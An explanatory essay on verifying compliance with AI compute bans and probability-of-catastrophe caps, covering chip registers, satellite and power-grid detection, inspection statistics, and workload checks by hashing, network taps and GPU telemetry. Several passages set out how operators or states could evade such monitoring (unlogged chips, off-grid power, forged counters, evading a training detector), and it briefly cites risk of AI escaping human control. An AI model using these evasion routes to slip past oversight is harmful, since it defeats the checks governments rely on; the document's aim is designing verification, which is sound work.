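# Verifying Compliance with Bans on AI Development and with Caps on the Probability of Catastrophe

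## What must be established under each kind of rule

Proposals to limit catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) by law take two broad forms. A conduct ban forbids a described act, such as training an AI model above a certain size, regardless of the estimated risk in a given case. A probability cap forbids a developer from creating more than a stated probability of catastrophe over a stated period, and lets the developer decide how to stay within it. Outside AI, a speed limit is a conduct ban. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example of a cap from US civil aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

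Neither rule is much use unless someone other than the developer can check compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Under a conduct ban, an inspector checks whether a forbidden act took place, while under a probability cap, an auditor checks how the developer estimated the risk and whether the estimate is reliable.

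### Training, inference and the size of a run

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers give the network examples or tasks and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its performance. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests or do work. The same chips can often handle both training and inference.

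The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. FLOP per second is a rate, and relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the rate each sustains and the time they run. A chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a high-end AI chip of the mid-2020s manages in practice, would need about 63 years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand such chips would need 23 days.

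A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The rule can be a ban, or it can impose additional duties, as the European Union's AI Act does above 10^25 FLOP. A capability threshold applies a rule when tests show that a model can do a specified thing, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon.

### One developer, two laws

Suppose one law forbids a company that trains and sells large AI models from carrying out any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The limit is low enough that the company could not lawfully repeat the training runs of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

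To prove a breach, an inspector has to establish facts about an event: that a training run took place, that this company was responsible for it, and that it used more than 10^24 operations. Such a run leaves traces, including the chips bought and installed, weeks of electricity use, logs, saved copies of the half-trained model, and employees' memories. A determined company might hide or forge several of these. Inspectors and companies may also disagree about what counts as one run when a model is trained in stages, though the drafters of the law can settle much of that in advance.

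Suppose the law instead caps the probability of catastrophe from the company's systems at one in 10,000 per year. The company is in breach if its models, safeguards and customers together make a catastrophe more probable than that. No particular event constitutes a breach, and no instrument measures the probability, so an auditor would have to estimate it. The auditor would need a definition of catastrophe, an account of how the company's systems could cause one, a probability for each route, and some reason to think that unlisted routes contribute little. Test results and incident reports would inform the estimate, but the auditor would still have to judge whether it supports a finding of compliance.

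Whether a catastrophe occurs is weak evidence of whether a company has complied with a cap. A company running an annual risk of one in 100, a hundred times the legal limit, would still have a 99% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would not prove a breach either, since the law permits a small chance of one and the company may have been within that limit.

### Why competent assessors can disagree

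A probability of this kind depends on the assessor's evidence and on the model used to connect that evidence to the outcome. A simplified model might have three steps: an AI system attempts something that could lead to catastrophe, the safeguards fail to stop it, and the catastrophe follows. One assessor puts the yearly chance of an attempt at 1 in 100, the chance that the safeguards fail at 1 in 100, and the chance that catastrophe follows at 1 in 2. The product is 1 in 20,000, so by this estimate the company complies.

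Another assessor accepts the same test results and the same figures for the attempt and the final step, but thinks a system capable of such an attempt would tend to make it where the safeguards are weakest, and so puts the chance that they fail at 1 in 20. The product is now 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the legal limit. Both assessors multiplied correctly and neither ignored evidence. They disagree about an assumption that the tests did not settle. An auditor can catch mistakes such as a route counted twice or a test result left out, but correcting them will not always make the two answers agree.

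Real forecasts differ enough to change whether a company complies. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments put catastrophic AI risk at between 2 and 12 percent by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the years and divided equally among five developers (a crude assumption, made only to get a figure per company), the low forecast gives each developer a risk of about 1 in 18,000 per year and the high one about 1 in 2,900. The imaginary company would pass under the low forecast and fail under the high one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general difficulty with rare or novel catastrophes, because the estimates rest on debatable assumptions and tend to suggest a very broad range when a regulator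 wants a single threshold.

Some probabilities are much easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate for a system over a stated range of inputs. Testers then make many small random changes to those inputs, record how the system responds, and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The paper applies this method to an automatic braking system, which suits it because testers can provoke the failure easily and as often as they like. Nobody can do that with a catastrophe. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, and misuse by attackers is one of the main risks that a cap on the probability of catastrophe would have to cover.

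### Missed breaches and false alarms

Any verification scheme can miss a breach that occurred or allege one that did not. Under the ban, an inspector misses a breach when a company trains a large model in a building nobody knew about. A false alarm arises when, say, the inspector mistakes a data centre that is busy serving customers for a training site. Making the inspector quicker to accuse reduces missed breaches but increases false alarms. Later evidence can expose either mistake, such as when an employee comes forward or the company opens its logs, so over the years a government can learn roughly how often its inspectors are wrong.

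The same two mistakes are possible in principle under the cap, but later facts rarely reveal them. The auditor can choose how to treat the uncertainty. If the whole plausible range must lie below one in 10,000, few dangerous companies will pass, but some safe ones will fail. If a single best estimate is enough, fewer safe companies will fail, but more dangerous ones will pass.

Many cases then depend on who bears the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) places it on the developer, who must show regulators that its risks are below the acceptable level. Under that rule, the company with estimates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000 has failed to make its case. If the regulator had to prove a breach, the company could probably continue with the same estimates.

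### The numbers proposed so far

Lawmakers have mostly avoided quantifying acceptable AI risk. Levy and Perl find no figure for it in the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, or the Council of Europe's AI convention. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' acceptance criteria are most often capability thresholds, which stand in for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company framework a zero for quantitative risk tolerance because the framework referred only to "heightened risk of severe harm" and did not define severe harm.

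Some proposals resemble a cap but specify no number. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that a very powerful system escapes human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. His own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. A duty to calculate is weaker than a cap because it sets no level at which the company must stop.

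Figures appear mainly in research papers, usually as illustrations. Wasil and colleagues give the longest list, with eight categories of harm and a threshold for each. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might argue that a system is safe to deploy, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) each give one example. The strictest number comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified in December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. His testimony appears in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Russell was describing what the human race would accept as reasonable, not drafting a law.

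| Proposal | Harm | Highest acceptable probability | Period | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | AI escapes human control, potentially causing extinction or other catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | Not stated | Developer, to a regulator |
| Wasil and colleagues | Unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 | Not stated | Developer, to a regulator |
| *Safety Cases* | Catastrophe unlikely to have occurred without the direct involvement of the developer's AI | 1 in 1,000 | One deployment window | Developer, to an evaluator |
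| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 1 in 10 | One year | Developer, which sets its own limit while no regulator does |
| Russell, in PC Gamer | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million | One year | Not stated |

The figures differ by a factor of ten million, but they limit different harms. Damage to infrastructure is a far smaller harm than extinction, so a cap means little until the law defines the harm it covers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. The examples of catastrophic harm in the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were much larger: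 more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars. The experts gave at least a 10 percent probability over five years to a catastrophe on that scale from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. That is about 2 percent a year for each kind, or some 200 times the imaginary company's limit, although the estimates cover AI worldwide rather than one firm's.

The period a limit covers matters just as much. A limit of one in 10,000 per year allows a total of about 0.75 percent over 75 years. A limit of one in 1,000 per deployment window allows about 1.2 percent in a single year if each window lasts a month. Wasil and colleagues give no period, so an auditor could not apply their figures until someone specified one.

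The effect of a cap also depends on whose risk the law counts. If it caps each company separately, ten companies at the limit together create roughly ten times the risk permitted to one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate the risk of each of three companies and the government caps it. This lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. These figures are illustrative judgements, but they show that caps can leave an enormous risk in place.

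A law must also specify whether it limits total risk or only the risk a company adds. Many developers now measure added risk by comparing a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. If each firm uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline, every release can appear to add little risk while total risk keeps rising.

### The case for each rule

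The best argument for a cap is that it limits the risk people fear. It allows a company to train a very large model if the company finds a safe way to do so, and it forbids dangerous systems even when they take little computation to build. A cap also lets the public compare AI with other hazards. In the survey of 933 Australians that Noetel reports, 94 percent expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. A law can express that expectation directly only by setting a level of risk.

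A compute ban is a cruder tool, as its supporters admit. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The chapter still recommends hard limits, starting at 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any AI output, because outsiders can measure computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly argues that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify even for their developers, whereas large-scale computing requires physical equipment that others can detect and count.

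A government can use both kinds of rule. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes both. For fairly powerful systems, national authorities would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is "below authorized levels", which the proposal does not specify. Training above 10^27 FLOP would be prohibited until there was international agreement to lift the limit.

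## Finding the chips and data centres

A limit on training computation works only if inspectors know the location of the chips that could be used to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into tracking newly made chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure that known chips obey the rules. The first two together would establish that no large group of AI chips is unaccounted for. Tracking new chips is fairly easy because they come from a handful of factories, but finding a hidden group is harder because it could be in any of a great many buildings.

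### The draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes such a system in enough detail to examine. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of AI far smarter than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Countries must report smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve them in writing. The draft also limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP.

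The draft measures computing power against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared facility. Chips belong to one group if they share a location, work together on a job, or exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each country has 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

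Under the draft, a country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search vehicles that leave. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections per country per year. Each one needs a consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil.

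### How many chips, for how long

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on how quickly it could finish a prohibited run. An H100 working at 40 percent of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.5 × 10^19 per day. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, and one of 10^22 FLOP about 290. The power figures below use Parshall's (2026) estimate of 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

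| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring line) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (prohibition line) | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 160 MW |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 16 MW |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 1.6 MW |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 160 kW |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 26 kW |

An inspector has to find a cluster of 10,000 chips almost at once but has months to find one of 100. The 16-chip limit is meant to make an illegal run on undeclared hardware too slow to be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of the rated speed, which is about two and a half times the speed used in the table and shortens the run from five years to two.

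Where the prohibition line is set matters even more. At 10^27 FLOP, the limit that Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute favour, all the times in the third column would be a thousand times longer. A thousand chips would need about 80 years to reach the limit, so inspectors could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips.

### Production and sales records

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the number of manufacturers at many steps in AI chip production, one to three, with the 6 to 59 that make each type of internationally controlled nuclear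 equipment.

Under the draft agreement, monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even when the relevant clusters are small, because monitors follow chips individually. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. This kind of production monitoring would be new. The closest existing measure is US export control, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably evaded it to bring between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

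For chips already sold, investigators would start from manufacturers' and distributors' records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Sales records identify the buyer but often not the building where the chips are. Epoch has located only 15 percent of the total in specific facilities, although it looked only for large ones and used public sources.

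Governments can compel companies to disclose their records, so they should do better. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a proposed US–Chinese deal, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. This is the share of chips found, not the chance of finding a given secret data centre. If the governments found the same share of Epoch's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would still be missing, and together those could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two hours. The project's notes, *additional research for plan a*, describe "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling of covert projects.

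### Registers and location checks

With a register, an inspector can test these records by picking a serial number, going to the stated address and looking for the chip. A missing chip is evidence of a breach even if nobody knows where it went. To close one loophole, the draft agreement treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. But a register lists only chips that owners declare or that appear in sales records, and the draft lets groups of chips below the 16-chip limit stay outside declared facilities. Countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers such chips into a larger cluster.

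Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country but will rarely identify a building. Someone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply, so an inspector would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

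In late 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing chips lacked the necessary firmware, that owners could decline to install it, and that a determined state could probably defeat its security. They regard it as a supplementary check, most useful against private evaders. Verification would therefore depend mainly on physical tracking at first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

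### Satellite images and cooling

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but would need large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site looks unusual from above. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

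Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images. It detected every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. An advantage of satellites is that governments already operate them and don't need permission from the countries they observe.

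These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to conceal. A facility of either size could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run within days.

### Electricity

Trustworthy power records can reveal much smaller sites. With cooling, a 16-chip cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average American households. Most businesses use far less at night. Parshall examined measurements from 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts and found only six whose average load was typically more than 90 percent of their peak. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out.

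Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at as many as 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. To find them, the utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. The United States already has much of the equipment for a similar search, since about 85 percent of its commercial meters record use hourly or every 15 minutes. Collecting the data would raise legal and privacy questions in some countries.

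Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about power monitoring, because a customer drawing 100 kilowatts is one among millions of mid-size commercial customers. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Parshall relies on the steadiness of the load as well as its size and assumes honest meters on a domestic grid. Neither method works well if the chips are part of a much larger customer's consumption or have their own generator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred. A government could therefore power a secret data centre without the public grid, and a government that controls the meters could alter the readings.

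### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Secret data centres need people to build and maintain them. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one visit a year from a hardware technician, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. Foreign intelligence agencies can recruit such people, intercept communications and track purchases. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To make informing safer, their draft voids confidentiality contracts that would prevent a report and requires countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection.

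Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence all have precedents and need little new technology, but they call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie without being caught, and whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. For example, if 50 people know about a site and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it within two years is 63 percent. With ten people, it is 18 percent. Nobody knows the true chance for each person, and a state could choose loyal staff and threaten them, so it is hard to derive a reliable probability from this kind of evidence.

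### Inspecting sites

An inspector who visits a data centre can usually recognise it, because racks of servers and their cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else. The difficulty is choosing which sites to visit. Developers might divide a training run among many small sites, and Rahman (2026) examines this possibility in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Parshall asks how many random inspections it would take to find at least one of these sites.

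If inspectors visit n of N possible sites at random, and K of the N sites contain a cluster, the chance that they miss every cluster is roughly (1 − n/N)^K. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip cluster, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 such clusters to finish within two years. By the formula, 5,300 inspections over those two years would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster. That is about 2,650 inspections per year, compared with about 30,000 by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

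The result changes a great deal with the size of the run:

| Size of the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |

The first three rows come from Parshall, and the last applies the same arithmetic to the draft agreement's prohibition line. A lower line forbids more of the dangerous runs, but it also makes violations easier to hide, because they need fewer sites. If there were only two such sites to find, inspectors would have to visit 78 percent of candidate sites within two years.

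The figures assume that an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips. If inspectors overlooked half of the clusters they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall also considers a less favourable case, in which small clusters may be hidden within much larger electricity users. Inspectors would then need about 6,700 visits per year for a 95 percent chance of catching the 10^26 run, and about 9,800 for a 99 percent chance.

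A country's own authorities would have to carry out random searches on this scale. If inspectors chose sites at random, the draft agreement's 20 challenge inspections per year would have about a 2 percent chance of finding any of the 131 clusters over two years. Challenge inspections are useful only when a satellite image, a power record or an informant has already pointed to a particular building. If the government itself is hiding the chips, foreign inspectors can't rely on its domestic searches or its meters, so finding the chips depends mostly on intelligence.

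### Detection targets in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long quantified this kind of search. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It plans its inspections around a quantity, a time and a probability.

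The quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The time depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if either is still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The probability is the chance that inspectors would detect a diversion of that quantity. Planners have used 90 percent as a high level and 20 percent as a low one, and they decide how many items to count, weigh or sample accordingly.

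An AI inspectorate could plan in the same way. In the draft agreement, the quantity is a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The agreement's timetable for finding existing clusters allows one day for those above 10,000 chips, 10 days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest, although the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. The timetable's deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at the drafters' faster rate. Parshall's calculations show how many inspections a probability target would require.

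Verifying a conduct ban therefore also involves a probability. Inspectors who find nothing can conclude only that they would probably have found a violation of a given size. But that probability measures the inspectors' own performance, so a government can test it. It could secretly install clusters, or equipment that draws power in the same way, and count how many the inspectors find. If they found all 30 in a fair series of trials, the government could be 95 percent confident that they detect at least 90 percent of similar sites. The result would be weaker evidence of how well they would detect chips hidden by a hostile state that is better at concealment than the people who designed the exercise.

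Nuclear safeguards have a similar limit. The IAEA's numerical targets work best for declared material, which inspectors can count and measure. Undeclared plants are harder to detect, though Scher and colleagues note that satellite images and documents from member states helped the agency investigate Iran's secret enrichment work.

The probability of detection needed to deter a violator depends partly on what the violator hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, that cheating is worthwhile only while the chance of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If the gain equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a rational violator. The required chance rises to 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty, and to 99 percent if it is 99 times the penalty. A government that expected a secret AI model to give it a decisive military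 advantage might accept a very high risk of being caught, so deterring it would take severe penalties as well as good inspectors.

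## Checking what declared chips were used for

A register can show that a data centre holds 10,000 H100s without showing whether the owner has obeyed the law. The owner could use those chips to answer customers' questions for a month, or to finish a prohibited 10^24 FLOP training run in three days. The inspector needs evidence of what the chips did, but the operator has good reasons to keep much of that evidence private, because it includes customers' messages, the company's code and its model weights.

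How much the inspector must check depends on the rule. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which establishes that chips only run permitted models, from training verification, which allows some training and checks that it stays within agreed limits. A law that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP but allows smaller ones requires training verification, which Lui considers arguably the more demanding of the two. Many researchers nevertheless want to start with inference, where each request is a small, separate job performed by a model that does not change.

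### From a record to a recomputation

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes a complete chain of checks for verifying an agreement between rival states. It assumes that the operator and its government may cheat together, and that the inspector's government may try to steal the operator's secrets.

A request enters a group of servers through a monitored cable, and the model's answer leaves through the same cable. The operator keeps a copy of the traffic and a description of the job, including the model, the software version, the type of chip and how the chips divided the work.

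As the data pass through the cable, a small device calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every character of the data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. The inspector receives only the hashes, which do not reveal the conversation. If the operator later replaces a record with a more innocent one, the new record's hash will not match the one the inspector received.

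Days or months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data they were computed from. The operator delivers the data to a protected group of computers inside its own data centre. These computers, which have no connection to outside networks, recalculate the hashes. If the data are missing or the new hashes differ from the originals, the operator fails the check.

If the hashes match, the computers run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. The machine that does the heavy computation never receives the operator's claimed answer, so it cannot simply return that answer even if it is compromised. The operator, the inspector and a third party each have their own computers in the protected area, and a result leaves the area only if all of these computers agree. The inspector may learn only that the sampled records passed.

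The comparison is difficult because computers round their results, and the order of the arithmetic can change the rounded answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, since it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A large model performs billions of such additions, so repeating them in a different order can produce a different answer even when no one has cheated. The overview proposes that operators record the details that determine the order. Most of these stay fixed while a model is in service, but the number of requests that the chips process together varies, so the operator would log it each time.

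One reader of the draft objected that exact repetition would require companies to freeze or re-engineer most of their software, and that serious work would then move to unmonitored chips. The author replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so to repeat part of a run, an inspector would need a saved copy of the whole partly trained model and the data used after that point. The author suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

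Even a perfect match proves only that the record is accurate, not that the work was lawful. How hard it is to check lawfulness depends on the law. Checking a model against a list of approved models is simple, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose requires judgement. Under the overview's proposal, AI systems would do much of that work by reading the records inside the protected area. Those systems will make mistakes, and a clever operator might write records that mislead them.

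### What a random sample can establish

Inspectors could not recompute everything, since that would take about as many chips as the original work. Random sampling makes the task manageable. If a fraction f of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

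1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of records are false, 300 samples find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The overview gives figures for other sample sizes:

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples are as informative for a company with a billion records as for one with a million. But if the limit is a fixed number of FLOP, the inspector needs more samples from a larger company, because a run of the same size is a smaller share of its work. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for a month. That is 1 percent of the work of an operator with 100,000 chips, and 300 samples from that month would probably expose it. For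 an operator with a million chips, it is 0.1 percent, and the inspector would need 3,000 samples for the same assurance.

The formula's most important assumption is that the records cover every chip's work. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips leaves 5,000 of them out of its log and reports the other 95,000 accurately. No record is false, so f is zero, and the inspector would find nothing wrong even after checking every record. The 5,000 missing chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in six days. Sampling the records would also miss any work done in an undeclared data centre.

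The records must also represent similar amounts of computation. If one record covers a single chatbot answer and another covers a month's work by 1,000 chips, an operator could hide a whole training run in one record out of a million. A random sample of 300 records would have a 0.03 percent chance of including it. If the records vary in size, the inspector can sample in proportion to computation instead, provided there is an independent check on how much computation each record covers. The operator must commit to the records before the inspector chooses the sample, and must not be able to predict which records will be chosen.

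The formula also assumes that the check always recognises a false record. As with site visits, an inspector can make up for missed violations with more checks, but false alarms may cause more trouble. If recomputation wrongly rejected one honest record in 1,000, an inspector who checked 3,000 records a month would expect three false alarms. The reader who objected to exact repetition also pointed out that a cheat could exploit this by keeping its violations about as frequent as the false alarms, until inspectors got used to explaining anomalies away. The draft says that the two sides would need to test the system for typical errors and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but it does not specify the procedure.

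### Making unrecorded work visible

Network taps are the draft's main defence against missing records. A tap copies the traffic on a cable. The simplest kind is a piece of fused glass fibre that sends part of the light down a second path. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a group of AI servers and the outside world, which would hash everything that enters or leaves. The operator could still run an unrecorded job inside the group but would struggle to get the results out, because the inspector could later demand an explanation for any of the outgoing data.

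For inference, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the tap handles mostly text and commands. Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of numerical data. The inspector must either monitor the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it. The overview suggests randomly sampling the traffic on those links, but engineers have not yet established whether simple optical taps work reliably at the necessary speeds.

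A tap also cannot detect information that leaves by another route, such as radio signals or small variations in the building's power supply. According to the overview, keeping such leaks below about a kilobit per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take 250 years to leave the building. The main finding of a secret experiment might fit in 300 bytes, which would take under three seconds. Taps therefore protect better against the removal of a trained model than against the use of hidden experiments to improve training methods.

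Power measurements provide evidence of what a chip is doing, because training and inference produce different patterns of power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current feeding a GPU, the type of chip that includes the H100, and compared it with a reference recording of the declared work. The method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The paper also found that the check can fail without warning if someone has corrupted the reference recording, so inspectors need to know where the recording came from.

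In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia's management software already collects, which reveal neither weights nor training data. Over five rounds, they alternated between improving a detector and looking for ways to evade it, testing 20 families of evasion on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would mistake 18 of every 1,000 non-training jobs for training. That is accurate enough for choosing which records to recompute, but the classifier's result would be weak evidence for an accusation.

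These readings come from machines that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. An external current sensor avoids this problem, but the inspector must then protect the sensor.

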